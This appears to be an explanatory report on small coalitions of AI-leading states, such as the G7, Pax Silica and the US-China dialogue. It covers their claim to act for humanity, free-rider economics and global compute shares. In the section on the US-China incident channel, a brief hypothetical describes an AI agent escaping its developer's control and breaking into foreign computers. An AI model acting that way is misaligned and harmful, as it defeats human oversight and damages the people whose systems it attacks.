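# Small coalitions of AI-leading states and their claim to act for humanity

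## What these coalitions are and how they began

A minilateral coalition, or club, is a group of states that is small compared with the United Nations, chooses its own members and acts on a shared problem. Since 2023, several such groups have taken up artificial intelligence (AI). The G7, a forum of seven rich democracies, wrote principles for AI developers. Britain began a series of international AI summits. The United States formed a partnership on technology supply chains called Pax Silica, and in September 2026 it agreed with China to hold a dialogue between their governments. The states involved host nearly all of the companies that build the most advanced AI, along with much of the chip industry and computing capacity those companies need.

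These governments often state their aims in universal terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most people have no government represented when the G7 meets or when Washington talks to Beijing. Defenders of small groups reply that nobody else can act in time on systems that only a few countries build. Both points may be true, and much of the argument over these coalitions comes from people stressing one and ignoring the other.

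### Basic terms

The G7, for example, chooses its own members. It has no charter or admission procedure. In 2014, when it was still the G8, the other members suspended Russia over the annexation of Crimea, and no outside body had a say.

A multilateral body, by contrast, is open to all or nearly all states. The clearest example is the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members with one vote each. Scholars sometimes use the word more loosely. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, which requires only that three or more states coordinate their relations by general principles of conduct. The G7 meets this definition, and Natorski counts it among the multilateral frameworks. The same chapter also cites the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, who treats inclusiveness as part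 of what makes a practice multilateral and distinguishes it from minilateral dealings. Pouliot's distinction is more useful for AI, because so many of the disputes are about who is included.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when it came out in March 2023 but is far behind it now. A later example is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that after the model's release, concern about cybersecurity showed signs of changing governments' reluctance to set firm limits on AI.

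Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. One large example is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia processors. A government can find and inspect a site like that much more easily than a computer file, because the site occupies land and uses a great deal of electricity.

A host state is one with legal power over a leading AI laboratory, a large stock of compute or an essential step in chip making. The United States qualifies on several counts. The Netherlands qualifies because of ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines. Two states can also have legal power over the same laboratory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, under British law, while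 its owner, Alphabet, is based in California.

An outsider is a state that is affected by a coalition's decisions but has no part in making them. The label depends on the forum. Germany is an insider in the G7, but it is an outsider to the talks between the United States and China, as is every other country.

### Why advanced AI invites small groups

Very few organisations build frontier AI, and most of them are American or Chinese. When Burnham wanted to know how worried he should be, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on one Saturday and arranged to speak to the head of OpenAI in the following days. A complete list would add only a handful of other American companies and several Chinese ones. The chip industry is similarly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train large models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and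 TSMC depends on ASML's machines. A government that wants to influence frontier AI therefore needs to reach only a few companies, and only a few other governments can help it do so.

The technology also changes quickly. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of a parliamentary hearing at which the prime minister read from a letter by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the letter, the institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute called it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

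Universal bodies tend to move more slowly. Chesterman dates the first organised campaign to regulate autonomous weapons to around 2009, and a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013. Governments then discussed the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but still had no treaty in 2025. Chesterman also recalls that, at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, governments had little interest in an ambitious new institution for AI and even less money for one. Chesterman's explanation is that major changes in world institutions usually follow a catastrophe, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second.

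Chesterman names the best-known exception, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, which every UN member has since ratified. Governments can reach a universal agreement quickly when they want one. On AI, they have so far mostly worked in smaller groups. By the UN's count in 2024, only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives.

### A short chronology

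The main forums, in the order in which they began or are due to begin:

- May 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process. G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima, Japan, opened joint talks on generative AI, which led that October to a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers.
- November 2023, the AI summits. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Meetings in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed.
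- May 2024, the network of safety institutes. At Seoul, a group of governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.
- December 2025, Pax Silica. The United States and six partners signed a declaration on technology supply chains, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026).
- July 2026, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created this forum for all member states in August 2025 and set its first session for Geneva the following summer.
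- September 2026, the US-China dialogue. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warnings about serious incidents.
- November 2027 (proposed), the Manchester Compact. Britain hopes to agree a text on AI safety with the G20, a forum of large economies, whose leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

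Several of these forums have changed since they began. Chesterman points out that the Bletchley summit led governments on several continents to set up safety institutes, and that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits also dropped "safety" from their names. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit.

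At a meeting in Washington in June 2026, the US State Department announced new Pax Silica signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, and put the number of supporting countries at more than 20 (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). Not every partner signs every document, and only ten governments signed a further one, the San Francisco Declaration, in November. Combs describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

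The US-China dialogue is newer and less settled. American and Chinese officials had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed. The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic consultations. President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of the visit.

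Their announcements differed slightly in terminology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it artificial intelligence throughout its bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). According to both accounts, the two sides would hold another round by the end of November.

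Progress since then is unclear. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the incident channel as something the two countries were still establishing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no new round of the dialogue. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

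### Effectiveness and authority

People who argue about these forums are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether a few states can control the technology, while others are asking what right those states would have to do so for everyone.

Whether a coalition is effective is mostly a question of fact. Chesterman lists the important decisions in frontier AI: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A few private companies now make most of these decisions. States still have strong powers over the companies, their markets, their infrastructure and their supplies, but they may not use those powers, and governments with some control over the industry may want different things. The tests of a coalition's effectiveness are whether companies change what they do because of its rules, whether anyone would notice a breach, and whether the activity simply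 moves to another country.

Evidence of that kind cannot settle the question of authority, which depends on who agreed to the arrangement, who can object to it, and whether the people living under its decisions ever gave the coalition a mandate to act on their behalf. Chesterman raises the same problem in an essay reviewing a book of more than 600 pages by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on the architecture of global AI governance. He found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book and no mention of an architect. An author can write that "we" must govern AI well without saying which governments or companies are meant, or why the rest of the world should accept their choices, and a coalition's claim to act for humanity leaves the same questions open.

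The US-China incident channel shows how the two answers can differ. Berkowitz notes that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that nobody has yet made clear which incidents would call for its use. Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's control and starts breaking into computers abroad. Washington warns Beijing within the hour, and the two governments shut the agent down before it spreads. People in Nigeria and Peru are safer as a result, so the channel is effective. But neither country had any part in deciding what counts as a serious incident, whether other countries should also be warned, or how much risk the American company could take.

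China has publicly declined to treat its dialogue with the United States as a substitute for the UN, where other states also have a seat. On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the talks an important pathway but said that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. Beijing may have tactical reasons for that answer, since it can count on more support in the General Assembly than in any group that Washington convenes.

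The UN Global Dialogue has the opposite mismatch. Nearly every government has a voice in it, which gives it a better claim to speak for the world than any club has, but it has no power to inspect a data centre or delay the release of a model. In practice the two questions affect each other, because a country that had no say in a rule has less reason to keep it and may host the work the rule was meant to stop.

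## Why a few states may agree where many cannot

When a government makes its AI companies delay a dangerous model, those companies bear the cost, while people in every country become a little safer. Other governments therefore have a reason to let someone else go first. Economists call it free riding when a government benefits from others' restraint without restraining its own companies. They developed most of the theory with pollution, fisheries and trade in mind. It gives reasons to expect that a few states can agree where many cannot, but also that the few will achieve less than they could.

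### Free riding and group size

The standard account comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will usually fail to act on a shared interest, even when they all agree on the goal. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution, gets back a tiny part of the benefit, and enjoys whatever the others provide whether or not it contributes. Large groups therefore need coercion, or some separate reward for those who contribute.

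In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for everything alone. Olson's condition is that the member's own gain must be larger than the full cost. Suppose a coastguard station costs 10 and is worth a total of 100 to the countries around a sea. Any country that receives more than a tenth of the benefit would build the station without help. Five equal countries would each receive 20, so any of them would build it, but 50 equal countries would each receive only 2, which is less than the cost.

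Olson did not expect small groups to do the job well. The country that builds the station ignores the benefit to its neighbours when choosing the station's size, so it will probably be too small. The member with the most at stake also tends to pay far more than its share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A large member can threaten to cut its contribution unless the others pay more, but the threat is weak because that member would suffer most from the cut.

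This last prediction is open to challenge. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two fishermen who each earn 10 and would earn only 2 if foreign trawlers moved in. Lobbying the government to keep the trawlers out costs 4. Either man would rather lobby alone and keep 6 than let the trawlers in and earn 2. So whoever first convincingly refuses to lobby keeps the full 10, because the other will then do it alone. A rich party is often in a better position to refuse first, so the strongest state in a coalition may not be the one that pays.

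Thomas Schelling, another economist, asked how many members of a group must act together before they benefit from doing so. One of his examples was ice hockey, where players left to themselves skate without helmets but almost always favour a rule requiring them when asked in a secret ballot (Taipei Times, 2005). In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. These members may resent the free riders, who gain more, but they are still better off than if nobody had cooperated. Schelling returned to the problem in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*.

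No authority can enforce rules on sovereign states the way a hockey league can on its players. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members must find it in their own interest to stay and comply. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of such treaties. In both, an agreement could do little to improve on uncoordinated action when many countries shared a resource.

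Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that compliance is the easier part of the problem. States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but they can withdraw or not sign at all, and many treaties ask for little that their members would not have done anyway. A demanding treaty gives its members more reason to leave, so it needs heavier punishments, but threats to impose them are hard to believe because they usually hurt the countries imposing them too. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the possible gains are largest.

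### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 identical states each have to decide whether to restrain their AI companies. A state that does so loses 10, but every state, including itself, gains 3. A state that acts alone ends up 7 worse off, so none does. If all 20 act, each gains 60 and loses 10, which leaves it 50 better off.

If *m* states join an agreement, each member nets 3*m* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*m*. The table shows these payoffs for several values of *m*, as well as what a member would get by leaving.

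| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0 (the other two stop) |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 (the other three stop) |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| 20 | 50 | no outsiders | 57 |

Schelling's *k* is four here, because a coalition of three loses by restraining and a coalition of four gains. Four is also the only stable size for a single agreement. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a later paper that builds on Barrett's work, gives the usual definition of stability, which is that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, taking the others' membership decisions as given.

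A group of four passes both parts of this test. If one member leaves, the remaining three would each get −1 from restraint, so they give it up and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join, because its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. A group of five fails the test, as does every larger group, because the members who remain after one leaves still gain from restraint and continue it. In the group of five, the leaver gets 12 instead of 5.

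The outcome is only slightly better than nothing. The four members net 2 each and the 16 free riders get 12 each, for a total of 200, a fifth of the 1,000 that the 20 states would share if they all took part. The four also cannot easily push the others into joining by threatening to stop. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a cooperating subgroup cannot punish free riders in this way without harming its own interests.

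Schelling also considered that the outsiders might form a group of their own. In this example, if four of the 16 outsiders make a second agreement, each of those four goes from 12 to 14. Five separate groups of four would include all 20 states and give each of them 50. This result depends on restraint being a yes-or-no choice. If states can choose how much to restrain, each small group will choose too little, because it counts only the benefits to its own members.

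In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out a version of that case for climate change. He found that countries with no way to penalise outsiders form stable groups of only two or three. Ten identical countries would split into five pairs. Their average carbon price, which measures how hard they try to cut emissions, would be twice what it would be without cooperation but only a fifth of the efficient level.

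### Adding a penalty

Nordhaus's solution was to penalize states that stay out. With the same 20 states, one that leaves the full agreement gains 7, going from 50 to 57. A penalty of at least 7 on outsiders removes that gain and keeps all 20 in, though at exactly 7 a state would be indifferent between staying and leaving.

A new club may be too weak to impose a penalty that large. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of only half a unit on each outsider, for example by restricting trade. Four members can then impose only 2 units, too little to attract anyone. An outsider breaks even by joining when the club has 14 members, and gains by joining a larger one. Smaller clubs shrink back towards four and larger ones grow to 20, so the difficulty is getting past 14. Barrett describes the same pattern in treaties with trade sanctions, where each country wants to take part if enough others do.

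Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 countries and regions. In the model, club members agreed to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, each with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

In one of his calculations, the other high-income countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would leave it about $8 billion a year worse off than staying out, but with a 4 per cent tariff, it would be about $44 billion better off. Most of the difference comes from trade, because the tariff benefits members and hurts nonmembers.

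More ambitious clubs were harder to sustain. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, the club achieved very little except at the highest tariffs, and even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. The higher carbon price made joining much more expensive without raising the penalty for staying out, and a club with few members had less trade to withhold. For similar reasons, a coalition that asked governments to stop frontier AI development altogether would probably need a much larger penalty than one that asked only for safety tests.

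For these results, Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders would not retaliate. He warned that the scheme could endanger the open trading system. He presented the model as an extended example for thinking about free riding, and left open how countries would negotiate such a club. The club also affected countries unequally in the model. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the cases with a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa uses a lot of carbon for the size of its economy, so it faced high costs whether it joined or not.

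The model therefore estimates when countries would join, not whether they would consider the terms fair. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders. A country with no interest in solving the problem is not a free rider, and members may owe it compensation if they want its help. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined trade restrictions with payments of this kind. In AI, the most obvious penalty is to deny outsiders advanced chips, and a country with no laboratories might reasonably object that it had done nothing to deserve that.

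### How well the theory fits AI

The journalist Moisés Naím popularised the word "minilateralism", which the political economist Miles Kahler coined in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím advised diplomats to invite the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. He called this the "magic number". For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation it was 21.

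For frontier AI the number would be smaller, since few states host the leading laboratories and chip makers. Having fewer parties can also make a treaty easier to enforce. Barrett stresses the large difference between two parties and three. If two governments deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to a breach by resuming the activity they had agreed to stop. With three or more parties that can renegotiate after a breach, it may be impossible to design a treaty that enforces full cooperation.

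Naím's number measures how much of a problem the states concerned account for, but not whether they will cooperate. Schelling's *k* measures whether they would gain from acting together, and Barrett's stability conditions concern whether they would stay in the coalition. The United States and China could account for nearly all frontier development and still fail to reach an agreement that both prefer to racing.

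Competition makes that outcome more likely. In the worked example, a state that leaves gains 7 no matter how many others stay. AI may be closer to another of Schelling's cases, in which a whaler who ignores a catch limit takes more whales when everyone else keeps to it more strictly. Suppose each restrained state also gives every outsider an advantage worth 1, in market share or military strength. A state that leaves the full agreement then gets 76 instead of 57, and the penalty needed to keep it in rises from 7 to 26. These numbers are also invented, but many governments do talk about AI as a race.

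Fear of accidents has the opposite effect. If a government believes that a dangerous model would do most of its damage at home, its own restraint benefits it greatly whatever other countries do. In the example, a state that gained 11 from its own restraint, instead of 3, would give up the 10 without any agreement. Much therefore depends on whether the leading governments fear losing control of their own systems more than falling behind a rival. Better evidence about the risks could change which they fear more, which is one reason shared testing might matter even without binding rules.

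Any agreement also depends on whether members can see what the others are doing. The group of four holds together because if one leaves, the other three notice and respond. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but a government may struggle to tell what a company is training inside one. If a member can cheat undetected for a year, it can get the free rider's benefits for that year while still claiming to take part.

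#### Leakage

Even a coalition that holds together may lose some of its effect to leakage, the share of restricted activity that moves outside the agreement. An AI company might train its next model in a nonmember's data centre, or its engineers might leave for a competitor abroad.

Suppose a coalition accounts for 75 per cent of some risky activity and stops all of it, but 30 per cent of what it stops reappears elsewhere. The world total falls by 75 × 0.7, or 52.5 per cent. If the members stop only half of their activity, with the same rate of leakage, the total falls by about 26 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of leakage in frontier AI. Leakage probably depends on how many chips are available outside the coalition and how freely companies can rent computing power across borders.

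Barrett noticed that leakage has one useful side effect. Members of the Montreal Protocol worried that production of the banned chemicals would move to other countries, which gave them their own reason to restrict trade and made their threat to do so believable. Similarly, AI companies under strict rules at home may lobby their governments to act against unregulated rivals abroad. They may also lobby to weaken the rules at home, which would be easier.

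#### Total effort and single sources

The leakage calculation assumes that a reduction of 52.5 per cent is worth roughly half as much as a complete one. That is reasonable for risks where harm depends on how much everyone does in total, which might be called total-effort risks. If a coalition cuts half of the activity, it prevents roughly half of the harm. Climate change is mostly of this kind, and data centres' electricity use and the volume of automated fraud are reasonable examples in AI.

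Other risks could come from a single source. One developer might release a model that helps someone make a new pathogen, or might lose control of a system that then spreads on its own. The coalition's share of world activity is the wrong measure for these risks, because a group with 95 per cent of the world's computing power has not prevented the disaster if a developer in the other 5 per cent can cause it. Schelling made a similar point about whaling. The outcome depends on the number of vessels outside the agreement, because if enough of them hunt without limit, restraint will not be worthwhile for the other whalers, however many of them take part.

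Restraint by a few can still delay the harm. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After two years, the chance that at least one has done so is about 33 per cent. If a coalition stops eight of them completely, the remaining two take ten years to reach the same total. This delays that level of risk by eight years, but the risk keeps accumulating as long as those two continue. If the only outside developer is 18 months behind the leaders and certain to cause the harm when it catches up, the coalition has at most 18 months before the harm occurs.

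How governments use the delay determines whether it is worth the drawbacks. They could improve defences against pathogens and cyberattacks, or negotiate with the states that host the remaining developers. If they do neither, they may only have given the lead to the developers least interested in safety. A coalition facing this kind of risk therefore has a stronger reason to admit its rivals than one concerned with total effort, where a few holdouts matter less.

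The models are little help in predicting whether such a coalition would be stable. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his calculations and wrote that they raise "a different set of issues" for the design of an agreement. He expected that many combinations of countries might be able to keep the world below a threshold, and that the agreement might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving. An AI risk that any one capable developer could cause is harder to contain than the case he described, because no coalition that leaves out such a developer is safe.

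### Objections from climate politics

Critics often complain that climate clubs produce mostly talk. One example is the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which the United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea launched in 2006. Its members accounted for around half of the world's emissions, so it came close to what Naím would later recommend. They set no binding targets, imposed no penalties, and closed the partnership in 2011.

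Naím became less hopeful about the G20. In 2009 he suggested that it could reach a major trade deal because its members made up 85 per cent of the world economy. In a 2013 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he called the G20 a sad sign of an uncooperative world, though he still recommended minilateralism.

Supporters can reply that these groups never penalized states for staying out or reserved benefits for members. Without either incentive, Nordhaus's model predicts very little cooperation, and the partnership's record fits that prediction. Universal agreements have had the same defect. When Nordhaus ran the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), he extended the criticism to the 2015 Paris accord, arguing that voluntary arrangements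 invite free riding. The supporters' reply is fair, but it concedes that a small membership achieves little by itself. The same criticism applies to any AI forum, small or universal, that relies on voluntary promises.

Another complaint is that clubs draw effort away from universal bodies. Governments have a limited number of diplomats and experts, and a summit of friendly countries is an attractive place to send them. A club can also give a government an excuse to avoid a stricter agreement. When the Asia-Pacific Partnership began, neither the United States nor Australia had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and environmental groups accused both of using the new forum as a substitute.

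It is hard to know what these governments would have done without the partnership. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against the main features of the Kyoto approach in 1997, years before the partnership existed, so the partnership can hardly have kept the United States out. Small agreements can also help larger ones. The United States and China announced joint climate commitments in November 2014, and according to many accounts of the Paris negotiations, these made a universal accord easier to reach a year later. A club probably does the most damage when it covers the same subject as a universal body and competes with it for money and attention, which is a real possibility in AI.

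Agreements among a few states also raise a question of fairness. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) summarises the usual defence that even an undemocratic deal is better than none when the problem is as serious as climate change. That defence works only if the deal reduces the danger, so a group that produces only communiqués cannot rely on it. Opinio Juris, an international law blog, responded to Naím's essay in *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), objecting that he and other commentators had all but ignored questions of law and norms.

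Naím anticipated that excluded countries would call his approach undemocratic. He answered that small agreements should be open to any country willing to accept the original group's rules. Countries that join later would still be accepting rules that others wrote, and the theory suggests that the offer may not attract many of them anyway. In the worked example, an outsider's payoff falls from 12 to 5 if it joins the four founding members. It would need a reward for joining, a penalty for staying out, or a part in writing rules that suit it better.

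## Who is inside and what share of AI and of humanity they hold

Two governments have legal power over most of the world's computing capacity, and well over a hundred have almost none. What an AI coalition can do therefore depends heavily on which states are in it, and so on how it picks its members. Economic models of cooperation often leave this out by treating states as identical, so that only the number of members matters.

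### How groups choose their members

The G7 presents itself as a group of countries with shared values, and it tied its code of conduct for AI developers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Natorski classes the G7, the G20 and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) as bodies whose membership follows economic status. Neither shared values nor economic status fully explains the G7's membership, which has hardly changed since Canada joined in 1976. India is a democracy with a larger economy than Italy or Canada, but it attends only as a guest.

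Pax Silica looks for countries with a useful place in the supply chain. Its seven founding signatories are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. South Korea makes advanced memory chips, Japan makes materials and machinery for chip factories, and Australia mines critical minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes its own AI chips, but it is not a member. The partnership aims to reduce dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

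The host government decides whom to invite to each AI summit. Britain invited China to Bletchley, and China signed the same declaration as the United States. Britain also invited countries with no frontier laboratories, such as Kenya and Rwanda. Each invitation covers only one summit, and the next host can invite different countries. Natorski adds that the British, Korean and French governments led the preparations for their own summits and gave other participants only ad hoc roles.

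Countries invited to a summit can also refuse to sign its statement. More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement in 2025, including China, India and Brazil, but the United States and Britain did not. Natorski links their refusal to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

### Where the computing power is

According to the newest measurements, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for every other country. The American lead is growing. In the first half of 2026 the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute, the Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

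Epoch's researchers estimated these shares mainly from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory, so trade records give a good idea of where they go next. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

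Smuggling complicates any count that relies on customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch also estimated how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

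The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China has the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 per cent. If smuggling were at the top of Epoch's range, the share would be 16 or 17 per cent, still far below that of the United States.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* used an earlier method, listing large computing clusters one by one, and put the United States at about three-quarters of world computing performance in May 2025 and China at 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and were lower bounds. The two methods agree closely on the American share, though both come from Epoch.

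Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Counting data centres is simpler than measuring computing capacity but less informative, because they vary widely in size. Epoch estimates that Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

#### Location, ownership and use

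A country may not control the AI chips on its territory. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities separated three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country could have a lot of compute on its territory even if an American company owned all the data centres there and filled them with Nvidia chips.

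The study covered nine public cloud providers, which together have about 70 per cent of the market, and found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and they were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 had facilities suitable for training AI. The study did not cover smaller cloud companies or private clusters such as xAI's Colossus, so it is a better guide to which countries have public facilities than to how much compute each has.

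Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But the owners are often not the users. Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI, and customers abroad can use American data centres over the internet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same warning about the cluster data.

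In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the whole industry into 137 positions, from raw materials to finished models, and found similar mismatches across it. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, but four are in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. They caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

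### Laboratories and chip factories

Frontier laboratories are even more concentrated than compute. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power that developers have used to train frontier models, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models. The database covers selected models with estimated training compute, so it may miss secret projects. When developers from several countries built a model together, it gives each country an equal share, regardless of how much each contributed.

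Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

TSMC makes AI chips in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and also does much of the advanced packaging. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

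Taiwan is essential to the AI industry because the chips are made there, but it is not in the G7 or the G20, did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, and is not among the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica. The United States and China could agree on rules for nearly every frontier laboratory in the world without involving Taiwan's government.

### Members, people and compute

The next table combines Epoch's compute shares with the UN's population estimates for 2025, when the world had about 8,232 million people.

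| Group | Members or signatories | Share of world population | Share of AI compute | China in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries | 10% | 72–90% | No |
| Bletchley (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | 60% | At least 82% | Yes |
| Paris (2025) | More than 60 | At least 43% | 10–28% | Yes |
| New Delhi (2026) | 88, including international organisations | At least 39% | At least 82% | Yes |
| Pax Silica, founders | 7 countries | 8% | 72–90% | No |
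| Pax Silica, August 2026 | 25 | At least 27% | 72–90% | No |
| United States and China | 2 countries | 21% | 82% | Yes |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | 58–79% | At least 82% | Yes |

The G7 countries have 790 million people, or 9.6 per cent of the world's 8,232 million. The United States has 347 million, Japan 123 million, Germany 84 million, Britain 70 million, France 67 million, Italy 59 million and Canada 40 million. The United States has 72 per cent of the compute. The other six members have an unknown part of the 18 per cent outside the United States and China, so the G7's share is between 72 and 90 per cent.

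The United States and China together have 1,763 million people, or 21.4 per cent of the world's population. China accounts for 1,416 million of them. The United States has a 72 per cent share of compute and China has 10 per cent, for a combined 82 per cent.

Several of the population figures are minimums. The Paris figure counts only China, India, Brazil and the EU, and the New Delhi figure counts only India, China and the United States, so both are too low. The Pax Silica figure depends on how one counts the EU. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but Germany and the Netherlands also signed for themselves. Counting only those two EU members gives the 27 per cent in the table, and counting the whole EU gives 31 per cent. India, which signed in February 2026, accounts for 18 percentage points of either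 figure.

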